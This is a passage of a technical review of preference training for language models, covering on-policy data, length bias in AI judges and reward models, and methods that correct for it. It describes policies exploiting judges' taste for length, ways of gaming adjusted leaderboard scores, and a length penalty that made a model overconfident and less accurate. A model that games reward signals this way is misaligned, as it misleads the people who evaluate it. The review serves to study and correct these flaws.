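| Off-policy pairs | 27.9% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 14.7% |
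| On-policy pairs | 27.3% | 15.2% | 25.1% | 15.3% |
| HyPO | 27.9% | 18.1% | 27.2% | 18.2% |
| Half of each | 29.4% | 20.6% | 29.1% | 21.1% |

Li and Khashabi tried to get the same benefit by making the policy's own samples more varied. Raising the temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%, and prompting the model for different answers lowered it to 21.4%. Both methods also lowered the answers' average reward. Keeping only the best 40% of UltraFeedback's pairs and mixing them with an equal number of on-policy pairs improved the result further. The other models' answers therefore seem to help because many of them are good, and variety alone seems to help little.

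### Some models need other models' answers first

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, found that the better source depends on the starting model. They trained three models for two rounds of DPO, trying every order of off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback and pairs sampled from the current policy. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all of them. These are again length-controlled win rates:

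| Data in each round | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B SFT | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Off-policy | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| On-policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

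Llama did best with on-policy pairs in both rounds. Zephyr gained more from off-policy pairs in the first round. After that off-policy round, on-policy pairs added 12.5 points, while more off-policy pairs added only 3.0. Phi-2 barely improved with either source, and on-policy pairs made it slightly worse when used in the first round or after off-policy pairs.

Sun and colleagues conclude that preference training has two stages. In "preference injection", a model benefits most from varied answers, which help it learn what the judge likes. In "preference fine-tuning", it benefits more from high-quality answers, which it can by then produce itself. To identify a model's current stage, they propose testing whether the off-policy answers or the model's own answers better represent the text that the judge prefers. Without such a test, the account would be circular, because the only sign of a model's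 stage would be which data worked better.

A simpler explanation for the Llama and Zephyr results may be that the two models' own answers differed in quality. Meta had already given Llama 3 8B Instruct extensive preference training, so its own answers were good enough to learn from. The Zephyr model had only been through supervised fine-tuning and wrote short answers, averaging 824 characters. UltraFeedback's pool contained better answers than the model could generate.

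The starting model can't fully explain why results differ, though. Li and Khashabi found no overall advantage for one batch of on-policy pairs with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while Sun and colleagues found a 6.3-point advantage with the closely related Llama 3 8B Instruct. Both studies used prompts from UltraFeedback, but their labelling models and training settings differed, and either difference could matter as much as where the answers came from.

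### The quality of the chosen answer

Pan and colleagues' work helps explain why a weak model might start with other models' answers. In their experiments, better chosen answers consistently improved DPO's results, whether the rejected answers stayed the same or improved by the same amount. Improving only the rejected answers made little difference. Length could account for some of the gains if the better chosen answers were also longer and the evaluation didn't correct for length.

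Their formula for DPO's optimum, given earlier for strong–weak pairs, shows why the chosen answers set a limit. Suppose the rejected answers come from the reference policy and β = 1. Then π_l equals π_ref, and the two cancel:

π = π_ref · ( π_w / π_ref ) = π_w

The best policy simply imitates the source of the chosen answers. Pan and colleagues found something similar when they kept good chosen answers fixed and sampled new rejected answers from the current policy, a set-up that works essentially like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. Fresh samples on the rejected side alone therefore give DPO little chance to go beyond its chosen answers. (A smaller β does push the policy past them, which is how delta learning can improve a model with mediocre chosen answers.)

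A good chosen answer seems to help most when the policy can already produce something like it. The pairs from Tang and colleagues' final online policies contained much better answers than the SFT model's, but offline training on them achieved little, so finding the best answers available is not necessarily enough.

### A reward model that suits the policy

New samples also need reliable labels. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model that guided online training became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original pairs. More sampling therefore eventually stops helping unless researchers also update the preference model.

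The model that the labeller was trained from can matter too. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, described earlier, reward models often worked poorly when they and the policy were trained from different starting models. PPO keeps producing answers that are likely under the policy, and a reward model trained from the same starting model may represent those answers more accurately. This explanation is a guess, and such a reward model may also make the same mistakes as the policy.

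Kim and colleagues used a reward model built on Llama 3 8B to train Llama 3 8B Instruct, and on-policy data worked well. Li and Khashabi used a reward model built on Gemma 2 27B to label Llama answers, and on-policy data gave no overall advantage. These results fit the idea that the reward model and the policy should have the same origin, but Kim and colleagues also sampled new answers in every round, which alone could explain the difference. The PPO result may not apply to DPO, because PPO uses the scores directly and DPO uses only which of two answers scored higher.

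### How much of the gain is length?

Three of these studies report both plain and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. The table shows how many points fresh samples added compared with training on fixed or off-policy data alone.

| Comparison | Plain win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, HyPO against DPO | +1.3 | +2.3 |
| Kim and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, three rounds of DPO | +2.4 | +4.2 |
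| Sun and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, one round | +11.6 | +6.3 |
| Sun and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, two rounds | +26.2 | +16.7 |
| Sun and colleagues, Zephyr 7B, one round | −10.1 | −7.1 |
| Sun and colleagues, Zephyr 7B, second round after off-policy data | +15.2 | +9.5 |

Controlling for length removed between about a third and nearly half of the gains in Sun and colleagues' experiments. Llama's answers averaged 2,473 characters after two on-policy rounds and 1,723 after two off-policy rounds, so a judge biased toward longer answers would have exaggerated the difference. It would also have exaggerated Zephyr's larger early gains from off-policy data, which lengthened its answers from 824 characters to 1,903.

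In the other two studies, controlling for length increased the advantage of fresh samples. Longer responses therefore don't fully explain the benefit, but plain win rates can overstate or understate it. The size of Tang and colleagues' gap, and of the gains on Reddit summaries, is therefore less certain than the AlpacaEval results.

### Task, starting model and budget

Sampling from the current policy is a sensible default for maths, code and other tasks with checkable answers. A developer should include good answers from other models for creative writing and recommendations. If the model has to handle both kinds of task, a half-and-half mixture is a reasonable starting point, since it did best in all four of Li and Khashabi's comparisons.

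A model that already writes good answers can learn from its own samples straight away. A weaker model will probably gain more from a round of off-policy pairs first, though the evidence for this order comes mainly from Zephyr. A small test would be to have a judge compare a few hundred of the model's own answers with the off-policy ones. If the judge nearly always prefers the off-policy answers, the model isn't ready to supply its own chosen answers.

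Budget often decides whether developers collect new pairs from the current policy. Three rounds over UltraFeedback's 60,000 prompts, with two samples per prompt, require 360,000 new answers and 180,000 labels. An AI judge can supply the labels, but few developers could pay people to do it. HyPO is a cheaper compromise because its fresh samples need no labels. Developers can also reuse slightly old pairs, since light shuffling did no harm in Tang and colleagues' experiments. If labels are limited, Kim and colleagues' theory favours using more of them in the first round, when coverage is poor, and in the last, when precision matters most.

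Sampling one batch of pairs from the SFT model and training on it for a long time is the least convincing option. In Kim and colleagues' summarization experiment, the policy stopped improving after about one pass through such pairs.

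## Does a higher win rate over an earlier version show a better model?

Developers usually judge a round of training by the new version's win rate against the old one. Every pair in this test is a cross-stage pair, so the result is confounded in the same way as cross-stage training data. A judge who favours length will count any lengthening as an improvement. Even a policy trained only to reach a certain length can win, as one did in Singhal and colleagues' experiments.

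### A 60% win rate without any improvement

The new version's advantage can be split into two parts:

log-odds of the new version winning = m + ℓ

Here m is the advantage the new version would have if both answers were equally long, and ℓ is the advantage it gets from the difference in length. Suppose the new version's answers are only as good as the old one's, but the judge favors them for being longer. If m is 0 and ℓ is 0.405, the raw win rate is σ(0.405), or 60%. Setting ℓ to zero gives the controlled win rate, σ(0), which is 50%.

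If m were 0.405 and ℓ were 0, the raw win rate would also be 60%, but the controlled win rate would be 60% too. The raw win rate can also understate an improvement. If a version is better by 0.405 at equal length but loses 0.405 because its responses are shorter, its raw win rate is 50%, and its developer might discard it.

Gains in win rate build up over several rounds, and length could account for all of them. If each of three versions beats the one before it 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5³, or about 3.4 to one, and the last version beats the original 77% of the time.

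### OpenAI's length check

Training on human feedback made Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation models write longer summaries, so the researchers checked how much of the improvement came from length. They fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons with two inputs, the policy that wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. The logarithm is 0 when the lengths are equal, so they set this input to 0 to estimate how often people would prefer one policy's summaries to another's at equal length.

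Controlling for length reduced the preference for the models' summaries over the human-written ones by about five percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of the time. Its log-odds of winning fell from about 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of its advantage over the human-written summaries. Length also accounted for about a third of its lead over supervised learning.

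This is decent evidence that the summaries improved. But the researchers kept length differences small from the start by using only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens and asking for summaries of under 48 tokens. Chat answers that have doubled or tripled in length need a much larger correction, and there are fewer pairs of similar length to base it on.

The same paper's results on news articles show a further difficulty. Labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7, and the researchers estimated how much each model's rating rose with every extra 100 characters:

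| Model | Average length, in characters | Average rating | Rise per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model trained on Reddit feedback | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| T5, fine-tuned on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |

If we use these slopes to estimate T5's rating with summaries of 175 characters, it falls to 5.50, which is still ahead of the Reddit model. If we instead estimate the Reddit model's rating with summaries of 316 characters, it rises to 6.48, which is ahead of T5. The second estimate extrapolates far beyond the lengths that the Reddit model usually wrote, and Stiennon and colleagues found only that the model nearly matched T5 at similar lengths. Still, which model wins at equal length can depend on the length we choose.

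### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval has a version of GPT-4 Turbo judge a model's answers to 805 requests against a baseline's, which also come from GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the two sets of answers were equally long. Their regression has three terms:

log-odds of beating the baseline = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh( ΔL / s ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x

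- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline.
- **Length:** ΔL is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ is the weight of length for this model. The tanh function levels off, so a lead of 3s counts for barely more than a lead of 2s.
- **Instruction:** γ_x is how difficult request x is for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b allows the model's advantage to vary with that difficulty.

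Length-Controlled AlpacaEval first estimates γ_x using all the models on the leaderboard. It then fits the other weights for each model separately, so that adding a new model doesn't change the existing models' scores. Finally, it sets the length term to zero, calculates the probability of a win on each request, and averages the 805 results. The baseline still scores exactly 50% against itself.

Researchers tested how easily length could change the score by telling models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

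| Model | Plain win rate, concise to detailed | Controlled win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

Across models, the correction reduced the spread between prompts from 25% of the average score to 10%. It worked much better for Mixtral than for Claude 2.1, whose range narrowed only from 15 points to 12. Some of the remaining range may reflect real differences in quality, since an answer written under an instruction to be concise can leave out something useful.

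The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings, although the judgments were the same. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose from a win rate of 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost its 19-point lead over GPT-4.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value was 0.07 with 38 models, so the increase could be due to chance. Arena's main ranking didn't yet correct for length, so the closer match suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favoured long answers more than Arena's voters did.

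The regression can estimate φ only if the length difference varies from request to request, which is a particular problem when comparing versions. If training made every answer longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the length term would be almost constant, and the regression could not separate it from θ_m. Dubois and colleagues also penalise large values of φ, so most of the advantage would stay in θ_m, and uniform padding would raise the controlled score as if it were quality.

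### Style control on Arena

Chatbot Arena started as a project of LMSYS, a research group. It uses a Bradley–Terry model to turn visitors' votes on pairs of anonymous models into scores. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to that model, namely length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists:

log-odds of A beating B = β_A − β_B + γ_1·z_1 + γ_2·z_2 + γ_3·z_3 + γ_4·z_4

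The β values are the models' scores. To calculate each z, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values on one feature by the sum of those values, then normalised the result. A 20-token difference in length therefore counts far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for the long answers that contain them.

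With style controlled, GPT-4o mini dropped from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro had looked about equally good before the correction, with the April 2024 version ranked 11th and the May version 10th. After it, the April version ranked 18th and the May version was still 10th. Controlling for style can thus reveal an improvement between versions that doesn't show up in the raw votes.

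Arena estimates one set of style coefficients from everyone's votes, whereas AlpacaEval estimates φ for each model. Arena's correction therefore still applies to a model that lengthens all its answers equally. The correction assumes that extra length has the same effect on votes whichever model writes the answer.

The project is now a company called Arena, which still uses style control in 2026. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the extra features in its ranking model are for style control. Anyone can inspect the method in *Arena-Rank*, the open-source leaderboard code that the company released under its previous name, LMArena.

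Arena doesn't apply the correction everywhere. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the leaderboard for models with web search has defaulted to an ordinary Bradley–Terry model since August 2025, because style affects votes differently there. A length coefficient estimated from ordinary chat may therefore be wrong for another kind of task.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. LMArena has also introduced a version of its own leaderboard that controls for emotional tone.

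### What the adjustment takes away

The main objection to all of these methods is that they also remove credit for useful content that makes an answer longer. A correction with shared coefficients, like Arena's, subtracts the average effect of extra length. Suppose a certain amount of extra text usually adds 0.4 to the log-odds of winning. A version that uses this text for advice that adds 0.6 has a win rate of 65% before the correction and 55% after it. For a version that uses it for padding that adds 0.2, the correction lowers the win rate from 55% to 45%. The correction ranks the two versions properly, but it understates how much the first one improved.

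In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers gave the first three sentences of news articles an average rating of 6.23, compared with 5.54 for the news site's own highlights, which were about a third shorter. Adjusting for length cut the gap from 0.69 to 0.14. But when the researchers read the 20 cases in which labellers had most strongly preferred the three sentences, they found that the highlights left out a key point in 13 of them. So at least some of the gap that the adjustment removed reflected useful content.

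LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis doesn't account for this, and Dubois and colleagues call equal length a simplifying assumption. A developer should therefore look at both the raw and the length-controlled win rates. If the raw rate is 60% and the controlled rate is 50%, the new version's advantage is associated with its longer answers, and someone has to read them to find out what the extra text contains.

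### Can developers game the adjusted score?

Dubois and colleagues tried to game their own measure. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The plain win rate was 3.7%. The full-length answers nearly always won, so the regression attributed the losses to shortness and gave a length-controlled win rate of 25.9%. The penalty on φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain rate.

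Changing the length limit in a model's instructions can also change its win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, reports that the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model varied from 23% to 29% depending on the word limit it was given. Some of these lengths may have suited the requests better, so the difference may not all be gaming. Still, a six-point gain between two versions could come from a change in the length instruction alone.

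Developers can also optimise for features that a correction doesn't adjust for. In April 2025, Arena said that the experimental Llama 4 Maverick on its site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) allows companies to test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results before choosing which to release. If ten variants are equally good, the highest score will on average be 1.5 standard errors above its true value by chance. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until it has enough votes from after the release. The new votes should remove the effect of chance, but they won't remove an advantage in charm or tone.

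### Giving both models a word limit

An evaluator can tell the models how much to write instead of adjusting for length afterwards. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* did this with 802 AlpacaEval requests. Three strong models answered each request, and the shortest answer set the length limit and served as the baseline. Any tested answer over the limit lost automatically. A GPT-4 judge compared the remaining answers with the baseline without being shown the limit.

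Many models from early 2024 did not stay within the limits, which strongly affected the scores. The last column below shows each win rate divided by the share of answers that stayed within the limit.

| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate among answers within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
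| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |

Llama had the best win rate because it followed the length limits. When the other three models followed the limits, they won more often than Llama did. The answers within the limit may have been to easier requests, so the last column is only a rough guide. A version may improve on this test by getting better at counting words, so the evaluator should report violations separately.

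The paper also contains two direct tests of a model before and after ordinary DPO, scored in all three ways:

| Model, before and after DPO | Plain win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate with a word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 22.6% to 25.8% | 22.9% to 26.3% | 22.5% to 25.1% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 14.7% to 12.6% | 13.9% to 23.3% | 11.3% to 10.4% |

Llama 3 gained about three points on every measure, and its answers hardly changed in length, so it probably improved a little. The results for Llama 2 contradict each other. Without a word limit, its answers shrank from 296 words to 218, and correcting for length turned a small loss into a gain of more than nine points. When both versions had a word limit, the trained version showed no gain, even though it broke the limit less often.

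Both results could be right, because they describe answers of different lengths. The controlled score estimates how Llama would do if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, which average 324 words. The limited answers had about 140 to 160 words. The correction may also have left the controlled score too high. A developer who looked only at that score would have reported a large improvement.

The violation rates are out of date for 2026 models. In Yang and colleagues' legal study, giving Claude Opus 4.6 word-count targets reversed the length gap between documents, so at least one recent model follows length instructions well enough for an experiment.

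### Separating improvement from optimisation shift

Comparing answers of equal length avoids relying on a regression. A developer can sample each version several times per prompt and show judges only pairs whose lengths differ by less than, say, 10%. If the new version is much wordier, these pairs will match its unusually short answers with the old version's unusually long ones, and neither may be typical. Asking both versions to write a set number of words avoids this problem. At least two word targets are worth using, because the news summaries and Llama 2 both suggest that the winner can depend on the length. Matching length doesn't control for other changes, such as a new tendency to open with a compliment.

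On tasks with checkable answers, the score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. If the old version solves 400 of 1,000 maths problems and the new one solves 460, a preference for length or compliments can't explain the difference. The new version may have solved more by writing longer reasoning, which is a real gain but uses more compute, so evaluators should report the number of tokens with the score. These tests also don't measure whether an explanation is clear or a story is good.

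Usage data can fill some of this gap, but it has its own biases. In June 2026, Arena launched an agent leaderboard that uses signals such as retries and file downloads. Its "steerability" score at first measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made fewer mistakes had fewer chances to earn credit, and Arena changed the score in September.

When people have to judge the answers, they can rate correctness and usefulness separately, without knowing which version wrote each answer. Ideally, different people give the two ratings, so that liking an answer doesn't raise its correctness score. Judgments can still be biased when the version's name is hidden. In May 2026 Arena reported that, when it turned ordinary chats into comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. A test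 of two versions should therefore randomise the order of the answers and avoid having one version write all the earlier turns.

Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated Reddit summaries separately for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Extra length helps with coverage but not with accuracy, because each added sentence could contain a claim the post didn't support, and any such claim capped the accuracy rating at 5 out of 7. The models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries and, as expected, gained most on coverage, but they also beat the supervised models on accuracy.

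## Can length bias be removed without causing other harm?

Adjusting a win rate for length changes how developers read a comparison but doesn't change the model. To stop the policy from writing longer answers, developers have to change the preference data, the reward model or the policy's loss. Corrections at any of these points can shorten answers, but they can also make them too short or shift the optimization pressure to another feature, such as formatting or confidence.

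### Balancing the data

The simplest correction is to balance the data so that the longer answer wins half the time. The developers of ChatGLM, a Chinese chat model, grouped pairs of answers by their difference in length and balanced each group this way. For example, if the longer answer won 580 of the 1,000 pairs in a group, dropping 160 of those 580 would leave 420 pairs won by the longer answer and 420 won by the shorter one.

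Whether balancing the data helps depends on why the longer answers won. Dropping pairs at random from the 580 multiplies the odds that the longer answer wins by 420/580, which lowers the log-odds by 0.32 regardless of the quality of the two answers. If annotators had a length bias of 0.32, the balanced data has none. But if they ignored length and the longer answers were better, the balanced data has a new bias against length, and the longer of two equally good answers wins only 42% of the time.

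The results have been mixed. Singhal and colleagues balanced their Stack Exchange pairs by length, which reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09 but lowered the reward model's accuracy by 8.1 points. According to the survey by Lamparth and colleagues, the resulting policy won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On RLCD, where balancing hardly reduced the correlation, the policy won only 44%.

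### Adding pairs that separate length from content

*RRM* adds pairs instead of dropping them, using answers written for other prompts. An on-topic answer beats a borrowed one, and two borrowed answers tie. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

The loss on a pair of irrelevant answers is lowest, at 0.693, when the reward model scores them equally (d = 0). If the model scores the longer answer 0.405 higher, the loss rises to 0.714, so training pushes the model towards ignoring length.

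With Gemma 2 9B, DPO on the corrected rewards reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% without the correction, and produced shorter answers. But the reward model's score on reasoning pairs fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. A reward model could also fit the extra pairs by ignoring length only when both answers are off topic, a case users rarely see, and remain biased on other answers.

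A counterfactual method from AAAI 2026 addresses this more directly by creating pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with similar lengths but different content. After PPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, the length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0% with the uncorrected reward model. However, Lamparth and colleagues point out that the method's length test for the reward model used only pairs in which the shorter answer had won, so it couldn't detect overcorrection.

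### Splitting the reward in two

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length:

r(y) = r_Q(y) + r_L(y)

Training fits the sum of r_L and r_Q to the annotators' choices. Extra terms in the loss push r_L toward correlating with length and r_Q away from it. Developers then discard r_L and train the policy on r_Q.

In the normal model from the section on amplification, the average answer grows by the covariance of reward and length divided by β, so it doesn't grow if the two are uncorrelated among the reference policy's answers. In the worked example, at β = 1, the annotators' preference for longer answers added 26 tokens, and the link between quality and length added another 24. Removing the whole correlation prevents both increases, although the second came with better answers.

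At the same response length, ODIN's policies scored higher against the SFT model than ordinary policies did. Later tests were less favourable. When Bu and colleagues re-implemented ODIN on WebGPT, it won 28% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 31%, though its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261).

### Subtracting length from the score

Developers can also correct a finished reward model. Post-hoc calibration plots its scores against answer length, fits a smooth curve f through them, and subtracts the curve:

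r′(y) = r(y) − γ · f( L(y) )

The fit is a local regression, so each point on the curve depends mostly on answers of similar length, and the curve can flatten where the reward does. At γ = 1, the whole curve is subtracted from the scores. Suppose answers of about 100 tokens score 1.5 on average and answers of about 300 tokens score 2.1. A short answer that scored 1.9 then gets 0.4 and a long one that scored 2.4 gets 0.3, so the short answer now ranks higher. This reversal is right only if true quality doesn't depend on length, which is the method's main assumption.

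Fein and colleagues instead change what the reward model computes internally. Its last layer turns a list of activations h into a score. They average the activations for padded correct maths solutions, subtract the average for concise correct solutions, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents padding, which they remove from every answer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

Removing the component along a unit-length padding direction p from a reward model's final hidden state h changes the score by −(p · h)(w · p), where w is the last layer's weights. Suppose w · p is 0.5, and p · h is 3 for a padded answer and 1 for a concise one. The padded answer's score falls by 1.5 and the concise answer's by 0.5, which removes a one-point advantage for padding. If the reward model penalises padding, w · p would be negative, and the same operation would raise the padded answer's score.

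This matters because several recent reward models err that way. On a broad benchmark, the method cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for the old DeBERTa model, but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Average accuracy over five reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Both sets of solutions are correct, so p should capture padding better than a correlation with length does, at least for maths. Fein and colleagues had to build a new direction from AlpacaEval answers for best-of-N selection on that benchmark.

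### When people want the longer answer

Bu and colleagues measured the drawbacks of some of these corrections. Balancing the WebGPT data lowered the reward model's accuracy by 3.2 points. After PPO with this reward model, the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the SFT model. GPT-4o preferred these shorter answers to the ordinary PPO policy's in 25% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary policy's answers in 45%.

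Both balancing and ODIN more than doubled the reward model's error rate on "length-sensitive" prompts, where annotators had chosen the longer answer. Some of this increase was inevitable, because any correction that lowers the scores of long answers will make more errors on prompts where the longer answer was chosen. The policy's losses to ordinary PPO are better evidence of harm, because they don't depend on how the prompts were sorted.

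Their own method keeps ODIN's two outputs but adds the length output back with a weight that depends on the prompt, so an answer to a request for a detailed explanation can still earn credit for length. The policy trained this way won 37% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 28%, with answers of 228 tokens compared with PPO's 261. The result comes from a single training run.

### Correcting the policy's loss

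DPO has no separate reward model to edit, so its corrections go into the loss. Park and colleagues' version, R-DPO, adds a length term:

−log σ( r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) + α( |chosen| − |rejected| ) )

Here |chosen| and |rejected| are lengths in tokens. When the longer answer wins, the length term accounts for part of the label, so the policy learns less from it. At the ideal optimum, the length term is equivalent to subtracting α from the reward for each token in the answer.

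Choosing α means guessing how strongly annotators favor longer answers. Setting α = 0.005 implies that an answer 100 tokens longer than an equally good one wins 62% of the time, and α = 0.02 implies 88%. If annotators actually prefer the longer answer 60% of the time, α = 0.02 forces the policy to give it an implicit reward 1.6 lower than the shorter answer's.

Length-normalised versions of DPO divide each answer's log-ratio by its token count. In the earlier example with 200- and 100-token answers, this would make the two implicit rewards equal. Normalising removes DPO's own sensitivity to length, but the labels still favour longer answers because annotators do. SamPO is also designed to remove DPO's sensitivity to length, but compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers.

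*BA-DPO* estimates the bias during training instead of fixing it in advance:

−log σ( r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) + θ · Δ )

Δ is 1 if only the chosen answer has a declared feature, −1 if only the rejected one has it, and 0 otherwise. An answer has the length feature if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other answer. Training fits θ and the policy together, either with one value of θ for all annotators or with a separate adjustment for each.

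This reweights the pairs. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With θ at 0.8, close to the value learned for the smaller model below, the weight is 0.31 when the much longer answer wins and 0.69 when the much shorter one wins. If longer answers win 73% of these pairs, the net push towards length falls from 0.23 to 0.04.

The labels can't determine θ completely, though. The method's developers prove that moving an amount c from θ into the reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged but multiplies the policy's odds of giving an answer with the feature by e^(c/β). At β = 0.1, a c of 0.4 multiplies those odds by about 55. The labels are therefore equally consistent with biased annotators and with a valuable feature. By default, training keeps the policy close to the reference model's rate for the feature, but whoever trains the model can choose another target. The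 method's developers rightly call the choice of target normative.

### The comparison on human labels

*BA-DPO* compared these corrections on the human judgments in MultiPref, using Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.1 8B with three training runs per method. The accuracy gap in the table is the accuracy of the policy's implicit reward in predicting annotators' choices on pairs with a large length difference, minus its accuracy on other pairs.

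| Method | Tokens, 0.5B | Accuracy gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B | Accuracy gap, 8B | Judge's score, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 289 | – | 310 | – | 4.85 |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 | 6.52 |
| BA-DPO, one shared bias | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 | 6.10 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 | 5.73 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 | 6.70 |

DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens at 0.5B and 68 at 8B. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. R-DPO removed 77% of it at 0.5B and 89% at 8B, but its accuracy gap turned negative, which the developers take to mean that the policy had come to prefer shorter answers. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's, clearly so at 0.5B, as we might expect since SamPO doesn't remove the annotators' bias toward longer answers.

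The accuracy gap is a useful but imperfect signal of length bias. A negative gap means the policy predicts choices less accurately when the answers differ in length. A preference for shorter answers would cause this, but the gap doesn't measure that preference directly. Zero isn't obviously the right target either, because if the longer answer often won by being clearly better, a policy with no length bias would predict those choices more accurately.

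At 8B, BA-DPO's lower score could reflect worse answers or just shorter ones, because the judge's scores rise with length across all the methods. At 0.5B, BA-DPO matched DPO's score with answers 43 tokens shorter, which is more encouraging, although the scores varied between runs.

The method was tested more cleanly on data with a known bias. Its developers ended each answer with a first name and simulated annotators who tended to favour certain names. In a 0.5B-parameter model, DPO raised the share of names coded as female from about 50% to 96%, and BA-DPO removed 89% of the increase. The right target was clear in this test because a name has no bearing on the quality of an answer, whereas the right target for length is not clear.

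R-DPO also gave an early sign that penalising length may increase formatting. The annotators liked both. At R-DPO's published strength, α = 0.02, the 0.5B model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, and the share using Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 58% for the SFT model and 62% for DPO.

### Shorter, more confident and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features that annotators like tend to occur together, so removing the reward for one can make the policy rely more on another. They tested this by repeating the GRPO run against Skywork-Llama-8B described earlier, but subtracting λ reward points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times, including the one without a penalty.

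| | Starting model | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

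The calibration error is the typical gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The AUROC here measures how well that confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

The penalty shortened answers as intended. At λ = 8, the model also became more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. Training without a penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused both changes.

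A plausible explanation for the higher confidence is that the length penalty discouraged hedging. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" take up tokens, so the penalty gives the policy a reason to drop them. Reward models also tend to score such phrases lower. Fein and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty in a correct answer lowered reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. But less hedging doesn't obviously explain a 15-point fall in accuracy, and the experiment didn't test whether the policy had come to rely more on confidence to earn reward.

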